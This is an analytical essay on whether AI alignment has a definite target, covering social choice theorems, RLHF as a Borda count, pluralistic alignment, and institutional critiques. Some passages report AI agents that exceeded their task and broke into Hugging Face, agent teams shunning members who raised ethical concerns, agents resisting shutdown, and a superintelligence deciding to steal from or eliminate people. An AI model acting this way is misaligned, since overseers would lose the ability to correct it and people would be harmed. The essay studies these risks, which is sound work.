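Even if each person's values were clear, people negotiating over what a good assistant should do might not reach an answer. Großmann argues that alignment is not well-defined, partly because people's values vary and often conflict, so there is no single set of "human values" to aim for. This objection can be stated mathematically as the problem of combining many rankings into one. Scholars have studied that problem for more than two centuries and have proved that no method has every property one would want. Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already use one of these methods, usually without having deliberately chosen it.

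### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying should be legal. The chatbot could set out both sides (A), recommend a view (B) or decline to discuss it (C). Three equally large groups rank these answers differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A, both sides | B, recommend | C, decline |
| Group 2 | B, recommend | C, decline | A, both sides |
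| Group 3 | C, decline | A, both sides | B, recommend |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whatever the chatbot does, two thirds of people would prefer one particular alternative. The majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in the 1780s.

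In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and asked for four things:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- Independence: the collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they put C.
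- Consistency: the collective ranking contains no cycles.
- No dictator: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets every one except consistency.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to the people who compare answers for RLHF. In one of his examples, 30 per cent rank three answers A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. B has the most first choices. But if C, which has the fewest, is eliminated and its votes go to those voters' second choice, A wins by 55 to 45. (The paper swaps these two results and doesn't mention that the rankings form a cycle.) Two companies could therefore collect identical preferences and train different models, so Mishra wants developers to disclose their voting rules.

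He also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that unanimity can conflict with letting even two people each decide a private matter. Sen imagined a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would sooner read it himself than expose the other man to it. The lewd man would most enjoy making the prude read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides about his own reading, the prude won't read the book and the lewd man will. Yet both would prefer that the prude read it. (Mishra's own version, about statements on a political party, produces no contradiction with the rankings he gives.)

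Mishra concludes that RLHF can align a model with particular groups but never with everyone, and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. This goes further than the theorems, which show that every rule fails for some pattern of preferences. A real population might not have such a pattern. For instance, majority preferences never form a cycle if the possible answers run along a line from cautious to permissive and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal.

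Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) allows that Arrow's conditions may not apply to an AI system, and relies more on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Adding people whose lives are worth living, though less good, to a small and very happy population seems to make things no worse. Sharing everything out equally, in a way that raises average happiness, then seems an improvement. But the resulting population is larger and less happy than the original, and many people judge it worse. One person can hold all three judgements, which together rank the populations in a cycle.

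Eckersley's remedy is a machine that remains uncertain about its objective, but the uncertainty can't be small. If n judgements form a cycle, every consistent ranking violates at least one of them. So if the machine spreads probability across consistent rankings, at least one judgement must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. In the assisted-dying example, n is three, and picking one group's ranking at random violates each majority preference exactly a third of the time.

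### How RLHF counts votes

RLHF pools comparisons from many people and fits one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 people rank them B, C, A. B wins with 140 points to A's 120, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

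| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20% |

A beats B and C by 60 votes to 40 each, but B wins more comparisons in total because everyone prefers it to C. A reward model fitted to these comparisons puts B about 0.31 points above A and C about 1.24 points below A. Under the usual formula, those scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do. More data would not correct this, because the reward model assigns one set of scores, as if a single person had made all the choices, and no set of scores can reproduce these votes.

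The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Actual training only approximates these conditions, so the Borda count is an idealised description of it.

The Borda count breaks Arrow's independence condition, which gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the 40 people really rank the answers B, A, C. If they say so, A wins by 160 points to 140. If they pretend to prefer C to A, B wins by 140 to 120, even though nobody has changed their reported order of A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the people who compare answers for RLHF have the same incentive.

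The voting problem can also arise between different standards of judgment, as well as between people. In one public dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52.4 per cent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 3.7 per cent, and the combined one 25.1 per cent. They also trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, which is wide where the two standards disagree. Judging answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent.

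### When training overrules everyone

The Borda count respects unanimity, since an answer that everyone prefers to another gets more points. But a real reward model can't store a separate score for every possible answer, so it has to calculate scores from features of the answers. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) covers the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each person's preferences also follow such a sum. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that, even in this case, standard training can give answer B a higher score than answer A when everyone prefers A. Standard training can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when that ranking has no cycles and suitable weights would produce it.

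Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with only one person to explain how this can happen. In the example, answers have two features, and she gives the second five times as much weight as the first.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to her (0.2 × first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
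| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

She ranks the answers A, C, B, from best to worst. If developers limit the overall size of the reward model's weights, the model fits her choices best by putting nearly all its weight on the first feature, where A differs from both other answers by about a whole unit. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the model ranks B above C, the reverse of her order. Even if developers set no such limit, disagreement between people has a similar effect. If some people prefer A to C and others prefer C to A, any large difference between the two scores will be badly wrong for some of them.

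Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible reward models can still fail, including polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. Their counterexample has to become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible, using 8 answers against a polynomial of degree two and 112 against one of degree ten. The answers are carefully placed, so the proofs don't show how often a real reward model contradicts a unanimous preference.

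Hollender and Kraiczy restore unanimity for weighted sums by assuming idealised data, in which comparisons are equally long and point evenly in all directions. Ge and colleagues instead replace the training method with a voting rule that respects both unanimity and any consistent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) constructs reward functions that also rank first any answer that beats every rival by majority vote, as A does in the example with 60 and 40 people. These results don't contradict Arrow's theorem, because none of the methods has to meet its independence condition.

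### What a comparison leaves out

The majority's choice may also fail to give users the greatest average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF teaches the chatbot not to mention the grants, which greatly harms the few students who need them. As with the phishing email, the data are missing something important, in this case who made each comparison.

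Suppose a fifth of the students are poor. Information about grants is worth 1 to them and nothing to the rest, while the alternative is worth 0.2 to the rest and nothing to them. The information is therefore worth more on average, at 0.20 against 0.16. If students choose by the exponential rule described earlier, with β at 5, each picks an answer worth 1 over a worthless one about 99.3 per cent of the time. Yet they choose the information in only 41 per cent of comparisons, because each student's choice counts equally, however much that student needs the information.

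Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure such losses by dividing the best average benefit that a method could have achieved by the one it does achieve. The ratio is 1.25 in the grant example. A method's distortion is its ratio for the worst possible population. If each person makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

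(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. At that figure, users get some 40 per cent of the benefit they could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, so in the assisted-dying example it would give each answer a third of the time. When β is large, RLHF does at best about half as well. If developers also restrict how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the comparisons it has no upper bound.

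These are worst cases, and a typical population may lose much less. They also give little support to the claim that plural values provide no target, because distortion is measured against a target. Gölz and colleagues use average benefit as that target and show how far training can fall short of it.

### From "no perfect rule" to "no target"

Arrow's theorem also applies to governments. Each one makes laws by rules that break at least one of his conditions, yet the resulting laws are still definite. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) points to the huge literature on what happens when each condition is weakened, and recommends that alignment researchers use it. A society that gives up one condition still has rules to choose from. In the example with 60 and 40 people, majority voting selects A and the Borda count selects B, and both are definite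 targets. In Hadamard's terms, the problem lacks a unique solution until someone picks the rule, just as the shopper's receipts did not fix the prices until she added an assumption. People can dispute the choice of rule, but that is a weaker objection than saying that alignment has no target.

Arrow's theorem also depends on using only rankings. If people could report how much they valued each answer on a common scale, one could add up the values and rank the answers by total. That ranking would respect unanimity, contain no cycles and have no dictator, and the order of A and B would depend only on what people said about A and B. Gölz and colleagues note that many comparisons from the same person would reveal how strong her preferences are, and the distortion could then fall to 1, meaning no loss.

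However, a common scale is also an assumption. Kelly's difficulty in comparing abilities with no shared units also arises in comparing people. One person's nine out of ten may reflect no more feeling than another's six, and anyone who knows that the ratings count has a reason to exaggerate. Gölz and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to a judgement about how much each person should count.

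A third approach is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple case with two answers, where half the users value only the first and half value only the second. Any policy that treats all users alike achieves an average value of 0.5, while one that can tell the two groups apart achieves 1. The paper's method learns to serve many overlapping groups from one comparison per person. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the average distortion for the group each method served worst was 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with Nash learning.

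This works for coffee because nobody has to drink what someone else ordered. It would work for a chatbot's tone, and perhaps for the Pell Grants. It can't settle whether a chatbot should help a stranger write propaganda, or whether a powerful system should allow people to switch it off, because everyone lives with the result. (Some critics would abandon the search for a common target in those cases too.)

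### Aims that nearly everyone shares

If everyone prefers a future in which people can still correct their machines to one in which they can't, any rule that meets Arrow's unanimity condition will rank the futures that way, however much people disagree about everything else. This is the dominance relation again, with people in place of abilities. The reassurance applies particularly well to takeover avoidance, as Jha and colleagues define it, because many targets would be acceptable and nobody has to say which is best.

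Critics can answer that such agreement leaves much unsettled. Suppose two people both rank a cure for cancer with humans in control first, control without the cure second, and loss of control last. If the best outcome is worth 100 and the worst 0, one person might value the middle outcome at 90 and the other at 99.9. To get the cure, the first person would accept any risk of losing control below 10 per cent, and the second only a risk below 0.1 per cent. They rank the outcomes identically but differ a hundredfold on how much risk developers should take. They may also disagree about who should hold the off switch. Mishra makes a similar point about present-day principles. He writes that communities around the world have converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but that there is no consensus on how to build these into a model.

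Strict unanimity is also fragile. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing with a statement, all of them would agree only about once in 23,000 times. A sensible rule should therefore respect near-unanimity, but the Borda count may not. Suppose there are 101 possible answers, and 99 people out of 100 rank A immediately above B. The last person ranks B first and A last. The 99 people together put A 99 points ahead of B, but the last person gives B 100 more points than A, so B finishes one point ahead.

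So a shared aim may survive Arrow's theorem and still get lost in training. Few people who compare chatbot answers are asked about loss of control, and even a preference they all expressed could disappear in the way Ge and colleagues describe. A developer who wants to keep such an aim would do better to impose it as a separate limit and test for it separately than to rely on a pooled score. The critics are right that a shared aim would not settle how much risk to take or who should be in charge. But it is enough to count some outcomes as failures by nearly everyone's standard, and to justify requiring any precaution that makes nobody worse off.

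### Extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky hoped to find much more agreement beneath people's present opinions. In 2004 he proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these wishes agreed.

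The proposal needs two kinds of convergence. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post from an online forum on AI safety, states the hypothesis for one person, that her values would settle on some definite set if she had enough time and resources to reflect. For humanity as a whole, different people would also have to reach similar values, and no one has shown that they would. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian who both reflected for a thousand years might each end up with a more sophisticated version of their original view.

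Magnus Vinding's essay *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018) suggests that people's moral judgements may depend so delicately on the state of their brains that even near-perfect information about someone today would not let a machine reliably predict what she would decide in a new dilemma. The problem would then fail Hadamard's third condition, stability. Vinding compares the task to asking how our ancestors ten million years ago would have wanted space to be colonised. They had no view on this, and one could extrapolate almost any view from what they did want. The difficulty is greatest for questions far from ordinary life. Extrapolation may be more reliable when it only corrects a factual mistake, as when someone asks for a medicine without knowing that she is allergic to it.

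### Fair principles and pluralistic models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that theorists need to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and need not identify the true ones. He considers three ways to look for them. Theorists could start from doctrines that already have wide support, such as human rights, ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, or combine people's actual views by voting.

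*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) argues that neither human intentions nor the popular standard "helpful, honest and harmless" gives enough guidance to an AI system that works in many fields and affects many parties. Both also neglect the need to justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. In the paper's account, the right target is whatever principles come out of a fair process. This makes the target definite without assuming that everyone has the same values, but principles can conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so the failure of unanimity described above could produce a model that prefers the less helpful and more toxic of two answers. A society that had agreed on its principles would still need a good rule for combining them.

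In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model could reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. Asked about assisted dying, it could present the range of reasonable views, adopt whichever perspective the user requests, or give each view as often as people in some population hold it. These approaches suit different uses. A student writing an essay probably wants the range of views, while a researcher simulating a survey wants the proportions. Someone still has to decide which views count as reasonable and which population to copy.

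### OpenAI's public consultation

In a small public consultation reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour. Participants came from over 50 countries of origin and agreed with the document about 80 per cent of the time, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changes. According to Longterm Wiki, it adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

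An average agreement of 80 per cent could result from scattered objections or from a permanent minority. Everyone could accept four fifths of the rules, or four fifths of people could accept all of them while the remaining fifth accept none, in which case the same people lose every time.

The study collected ratings as well as rankings. In a follow-up, OpenAI explains that participants rated six criteria for a response from −10 to 10, where the sign showed whether the model should do something or avoid it and the size showed how much they cared. Arrow's theorem leaves out this kind of information, though, as usual with such ratings, one person's 8 may not match another's. Participants could add their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so the ratings can't show whether an unexpected concern was widely shared.

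The consultation shows that public input can change a developer's stated target. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which proposals to accept, so the consultation was not a vote. The company made the final decisions even though it says that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone.

### Whether a fair process only moves the dispute

Großmann considers Gabriel and Keeling's proposal more plausible than a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People also disagree about what is fair. The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and defends some use of chance in algorithmic decisions. If all 100 people in the earlier example have equally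 strong claims, a lottery based on this idea might give them a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, whereas majority voting would always give them A and the Borda count would always give them B. Each procedure has respectable defenders, and people who know what each will produce will probably favour the one that suits them, so if they vote on the procedure, the 60 will choose majority voting.

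The dispute moves to the choice of procedure, but it may also shrink. People who must choose a procedure before they know which questions will arise can't easily tell which one will favour them. They are also more likely to accept a defeat if they may win next time, which is one reason losing parties usually respect elections. Some procedures are also unfair by almost any account, such as one that lets raters in one country decide for the rest of the world without consulting anyone else.

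These advantages depend on being able to decide again. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as evolving, with a process for changing individual parts in response to experience and public feedback. A person who dislikes this year's rule for political questions can argue for a different one next year. If a superintelligence permanently adopted the result of a single round, the losers would have no second chance, and it would be reasonable for them to fight over the procedure as hard as they would have over the values themselves.

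## Leibo, Farrell and Shalizi: whether institutions should replace the target

A fair process for choosing principles would still give AI systems a target, but some critics would do without one. People who disagree about religion, politics and money already share roads, courts and parliaments, and these critics think AI should fit into similar arrangements, regardless of who is right about values.

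### Order without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, trace much of the thinking about alignment to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It assumes that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. Their main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They think convergence is doubtful because many disagreements survive education and long discussion, but they don't claim to have disproved the axiom. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different geometry that is just as consistent and works better on a sphere. In the same way, they want to see what AI safety looks like without assuming convergence.

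Leibo and colleagues ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values. They would replace alignment with appropriateness, which depends on the conventions and norms of a particular setting. Other people uphold these through sanctions, which include approval as well as punishment. Members of a legislature may agree on very little and still pass laws because they follow its procedures. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedy writers but unacceptable from one that handles technical support, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues would therefore give AI systems more information about their setting and let communities adjust the norms for the systems they use. The systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them.

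A convention can work without agreement on values. Suppose half of all drivers would rather keep left and half would rather keep right. Each gains 2 from driving on the preferred side and 1 from driving on the other, but loses 100 in a head-on collision. Once nearly everyone keeps left, people who prefer the right will keep left too, and nobody has to settle which side is better. But the convention holds only because every driver would suffer in a crash, so it would not restrain someone driving a tank, who could expect to come through unharmed.

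Rejecting the axiom barely weakens Christiano's intent alignment, which needs only an operator who wants something. Leibo and colleagues also keep a minimal target, since they want the company that supplies a base model to maintain "fundamental safety guardrails" while others adapt the model to local norms.

Leibo, Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that people will converge on questions of fact, because standards of evidence vary between cultures too, although they allow that better information can settle some disputes. That concession is essential for safety. Communities may demand different amounts of evidence that a barrier will contain an AI system, but whether the barrier holds doesn't depend on what they accept.

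Their point about cooperation is stronger. Nearly everyone wants to prevent human extinction, but the agreement weakens once someone has to make sacrifices for it. Each company or country benefits from the others' precautions whether or not it takes any itself, and stating the goal correctly doesn't solve this free-rider problem.

### AI as a kind of bureaucracy

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi go further and doubt that AI models could have aims. Their *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They made the same claim with two colleagues in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They class language models as social technologies, along with markets and bureaucracies.

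All of these simplify. Officials can't know every citizen and buyers can't visit every farm, so they rely on summaries such as census categories and prices. Farrell and Shalizi call such a summary a coarse-graining. A language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text, and it connects its users, usually without their noticing, to the people who wrote that text. Every summary leaves something out, which benefits some people and harms others.

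Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted wheat into a few broad grades. This could favour the owners of grain elevators, who bought and stored the wheat. Suppose a bushel sells for 1.00 if it is at least 90 per cent clean and 0.80 otherwise. An owner pays 1.00 for one farmer's bushel, which is 98 per cent clean, and 0.80 for another's, which is 84 per cent clean. Mixed together, the two bushels are 91 per cent clean and sell for 2.00. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter.

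One would then ask what an AI system leaves out, how it changes power relations, and who benefits or is hurt, instead of asking whether it is aligned. For instance, a government that uses a language model to summarise thousands of public comments will probably learn the common complaints and miss the one letter describing a problem nobody had noticed. The three questions are good ones, and one can ask them of systems already in use.

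Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that an optimiser could take over the work of officials, who constantly weigh goals that have no common measure. In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, the American Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Farrell and Shalizi quote the remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Strictly, one can optimise a trade-off once somebody has decided how much each goal counts, but that decision cannot be made by optimising.

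The charge of a category error is less convincing, because a thing can belong to two categories. A company, for example, is a way of organising people's work and can also break the law. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared behaved like a bureaucracy in some ways, but asking who benefits would not explain why they knowingly exceeded their task. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to find out what its models tend to do under pressure, whether or not "motive" is the right word for that tendency.

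### Six problems under one name

The late Peter Eckersley, whose impossibility theorems came up earlier, founded the AI Objectives Institute. In an essay for the institute, Grietzer (2024) objects that people use "the alignment problem" for at least six things. Three are close to the meanings Jha and colleagues distinguish: avoiding takeover, reliability at tasks and good results for society. The others are making AI reasoning intelligible to people, protecting people's ability to act for themselves, and teaching advanced agents a human utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much people value them.

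People who speak of a single problem assume, often without saying so, that one of these is the key to the rest. Grietzer mainly criticizes what he calls the Berkeley Model, after a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In this model, the key is teaching AI a human utility function, so an AI with the right values brings a good future and any other AI tries to take over.

Grietzer objects that treating someone well doesn't require complete knowledge of their values, since people treat their friends well without knowing everything their friends care about. Such knowledge isn't sufficient either, because an AI could understand someone's values and not care about them. He adds that a model together with its software, interface and users need not have a single set of goals. Market pressure also influences which systems companies build.

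But Grietzer wants work on both safety engineering and better institutions. A company can use AI to pursue profit only if it has at least minimal control over the AI, and he acknowledges that his account assumes this.

### Good members and bad organisations

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether well-behaved agents also behave well as a group, as they should if safety depended only on having good models. They gave the same twelve tasks to single agents and to organisations of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, based on conduct that American federal agencies had penalised, the agents were consultants. For example, a regional bank might ask how to raise its profits when one answer is discriminatory lending. An AI grader scored each proposal for business value and for ethics, using standards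 adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap on the consultancy tasks was 2.92 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers excluded the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 on average against 0.38 for organisations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

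Transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided up the work, and an agent that only had to produce financial projections rarely considered what the whole plan would do. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

The effect varies between models. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between organisations and single agents in two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on some tasks. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

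| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more cautious by the same amount, which left the gap as it was.

The improvement did not continue in newer models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Opus 4.1, the gap was only about 5 points. Yet on the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team of copies will behave by testing one copy alone.

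It is less clear that the teams did anything wrong. In this version of the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis. The instructions are to write a program that catches at least 95 per cent of cases, which means 27 patients, and keeps the average cost to $1,000. Even a perfect program would have to spend an average of $1,445 per patient to catch 27. Within the budget it could treat only 14, half of those with sepsis. No program can meet both requirements, so a team that misses more patients has chosen a different trade-off. Srinivasan and colleagues call it less safe because they take the single agent's choice as their standard. Most people would probably agree with them about sepsis, but that judgement doesn't follow from the instructions.

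They found good evidence that nobody in the teams took responsibility for the whole system. Across all models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. The difference fell to about 4 points after controlling for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any part of it.

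This supports the institutional critics, since changing the organisation's structure restored good behaviour without changing the model. But the remedy worked because the safety lead ran on a model that made cautious choices once the job was clearly its own. An agent with bad aims would do harm with the same authority. Großmann argues that the difficulty recurs one level up, because a well-behaved collective can still cause trouble once it interacts with people, competitors and changing incentives.

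### Who can be punished

Leibo and colleagues expect some AI systems to seek power, as some people do. They would focus less on removing this drive from each system and more on preventing any system from dominating the rest, by having many separate bodies monitor and punish them. The obvious reply is that sanctions only restrain systems that others can catch and that have something to lose.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds problems with applying the usual ways of disciplining human agents to AI agents. An employer can dismiss a person, but shutting down an AI agent may be very disruptive if important work depends on it, and the agent may resist. Courts can fine or imprison people, but an AI agent doesn't by default value money or freedom. It may not care about its reputation either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about military deterrence,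 which works only if the adversary perceives threats and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment.

The economist Henry Thompson has put the problem in the form of a game. In Thompson (2025), *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, a superintelligence that cares nothing for people needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people can decide to punish it. Suppose trade is worth E to the machine, unpunished theft is worth S, and punishment costs it P. If it expects punishment with probability p, a detail added here to Thompson's version, it will trade only when

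p > (S − E) / (S + P).

With E at 5, S at 10 and P at 20, a chance of punishment above one in six is enough to deter theft. A machine that is good at hiding might face only a one in ten chance, and theft would then be worth 7 on average, so it would steal. People could respond by raising the penalty above 40. But if they have no way to hurt the machine, P is zero, and they would have to recover the zinc more than half the time. The threat must also be believable, because people will punish the machine only if doing so harms them less than leaving the theft unpunished.

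Thompson is nevertheless fairly optimistic. When people can't punish a superintelligence, they may be able to move to a rival one. If they can't leave, a patient machine has reason to keep them productive, as a sensible autocrat does. If it has no long-term interest in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so that it has to compensate them in advance for what it wants. Thompson finds that people do worse as each protection fails, and that the worst outcome requires all three to fail.

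All three depend on the machine wanting what people produce. Suppose people make 100 units a year, and the machine can either take 60 every year or seize all 100 once, after which they make nothing. It will take the yearly 60 if it values a unit next year at more than 40 per cent of a unit this year. But if it could use the same land and energy to make 80 units a year by itself, it would do better to get rid of the people, however patient it was, and their threat to stop work would not deter it.

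People do control some very powerful entities. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that human law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which are more capable than any individual. But a corporation depends on employees, who can refuse an order, talk to the police or go to prison. An AI system that did all its own work would not have that weakness. Leibo and colleagues say that AI might ignore or manipulate the feedback meant to guide it, and answer that people should design decentralised feedback that grows stronger when something tries to manipulate it. That answer does not explain how to build such feedback.

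### Training an agent to follow norms

A fine gives a thief a reason to stop stealing, but he may want the money as much as before. When developers still control an AI system, they can punish it through feedback in training, which changes the model itself. So when Leibo and colleagues want AI to learn norms from approval and disapproval, they are asking developers to train a model that recognises the norms of its setting and follows them when nobody is watching. OpenAI's faulty training exercises showed how such training can go wrong.

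The agents may also develop norms of their own. The agents in Shen and colleagues' consultancy sanctioned colleagues who raised ethical concerns by no longer writing to them, which worked against the people the proposal would affect. At least one agent at Hugging Face also followed its peers. Both groups had conventions that conflicted with those of people outside the group. A developer who wants the outsiders' norms to prevail has to train agents to follow those norms or enforce them.

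This is a more modest task than encoding human values, and some safety researchers prefer it for that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) observes that societies wrote laws without first resolving their ethical disputes, and proposes constraints that would keep AI agents from doing what the law forbids people to do. The constraints would apply to an AI's actions because its intentions are hard to determine, and they would give developers a definite target. *Superintelligence and Law* warns, however, that agents could comply with every existing law and still do harm, because legislators did not write those laws for systems with superhuman speed and scale.

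### When institutions no longer need people

Alignment researchers have also argued that good models are not enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their future without a takeover or any sudden jump in AI's abilities. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less visibly, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

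If AI does most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose to firms that don't, and the people they replace will have less to spend. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence that government, which makes the process harder to stop. All of this could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its operator asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

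They support this by describing mechanisms and incentives, but they can't say how strong the effects will be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because an economy in which few people can afford to buy anything might also struggle to pay for data centres, unless AI companies had by then become one another's main customers.

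If Kulveit and colleagues are even partly right, Leibo, Farrell and Shalizi have good reason to pay attention to institutions but less reason to rely on them, because courts, markets and legislatures have managed disagreement among people who needed one another. Thompson's protections would weaken too, because they assume that human output stays valuable.

Kulveit and colleagues also keep the word "alignment", which they apply to institutions as well as AI to mean how far a system satisfies what people want. They need some such standard to say that an economy is getting worse for people while its output grows. Leibo and colleagues need one too, since they judge arrangements by whether people can flourish and live together without violent conflict.

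## Friederich and Dung: whether there is one problem to solve

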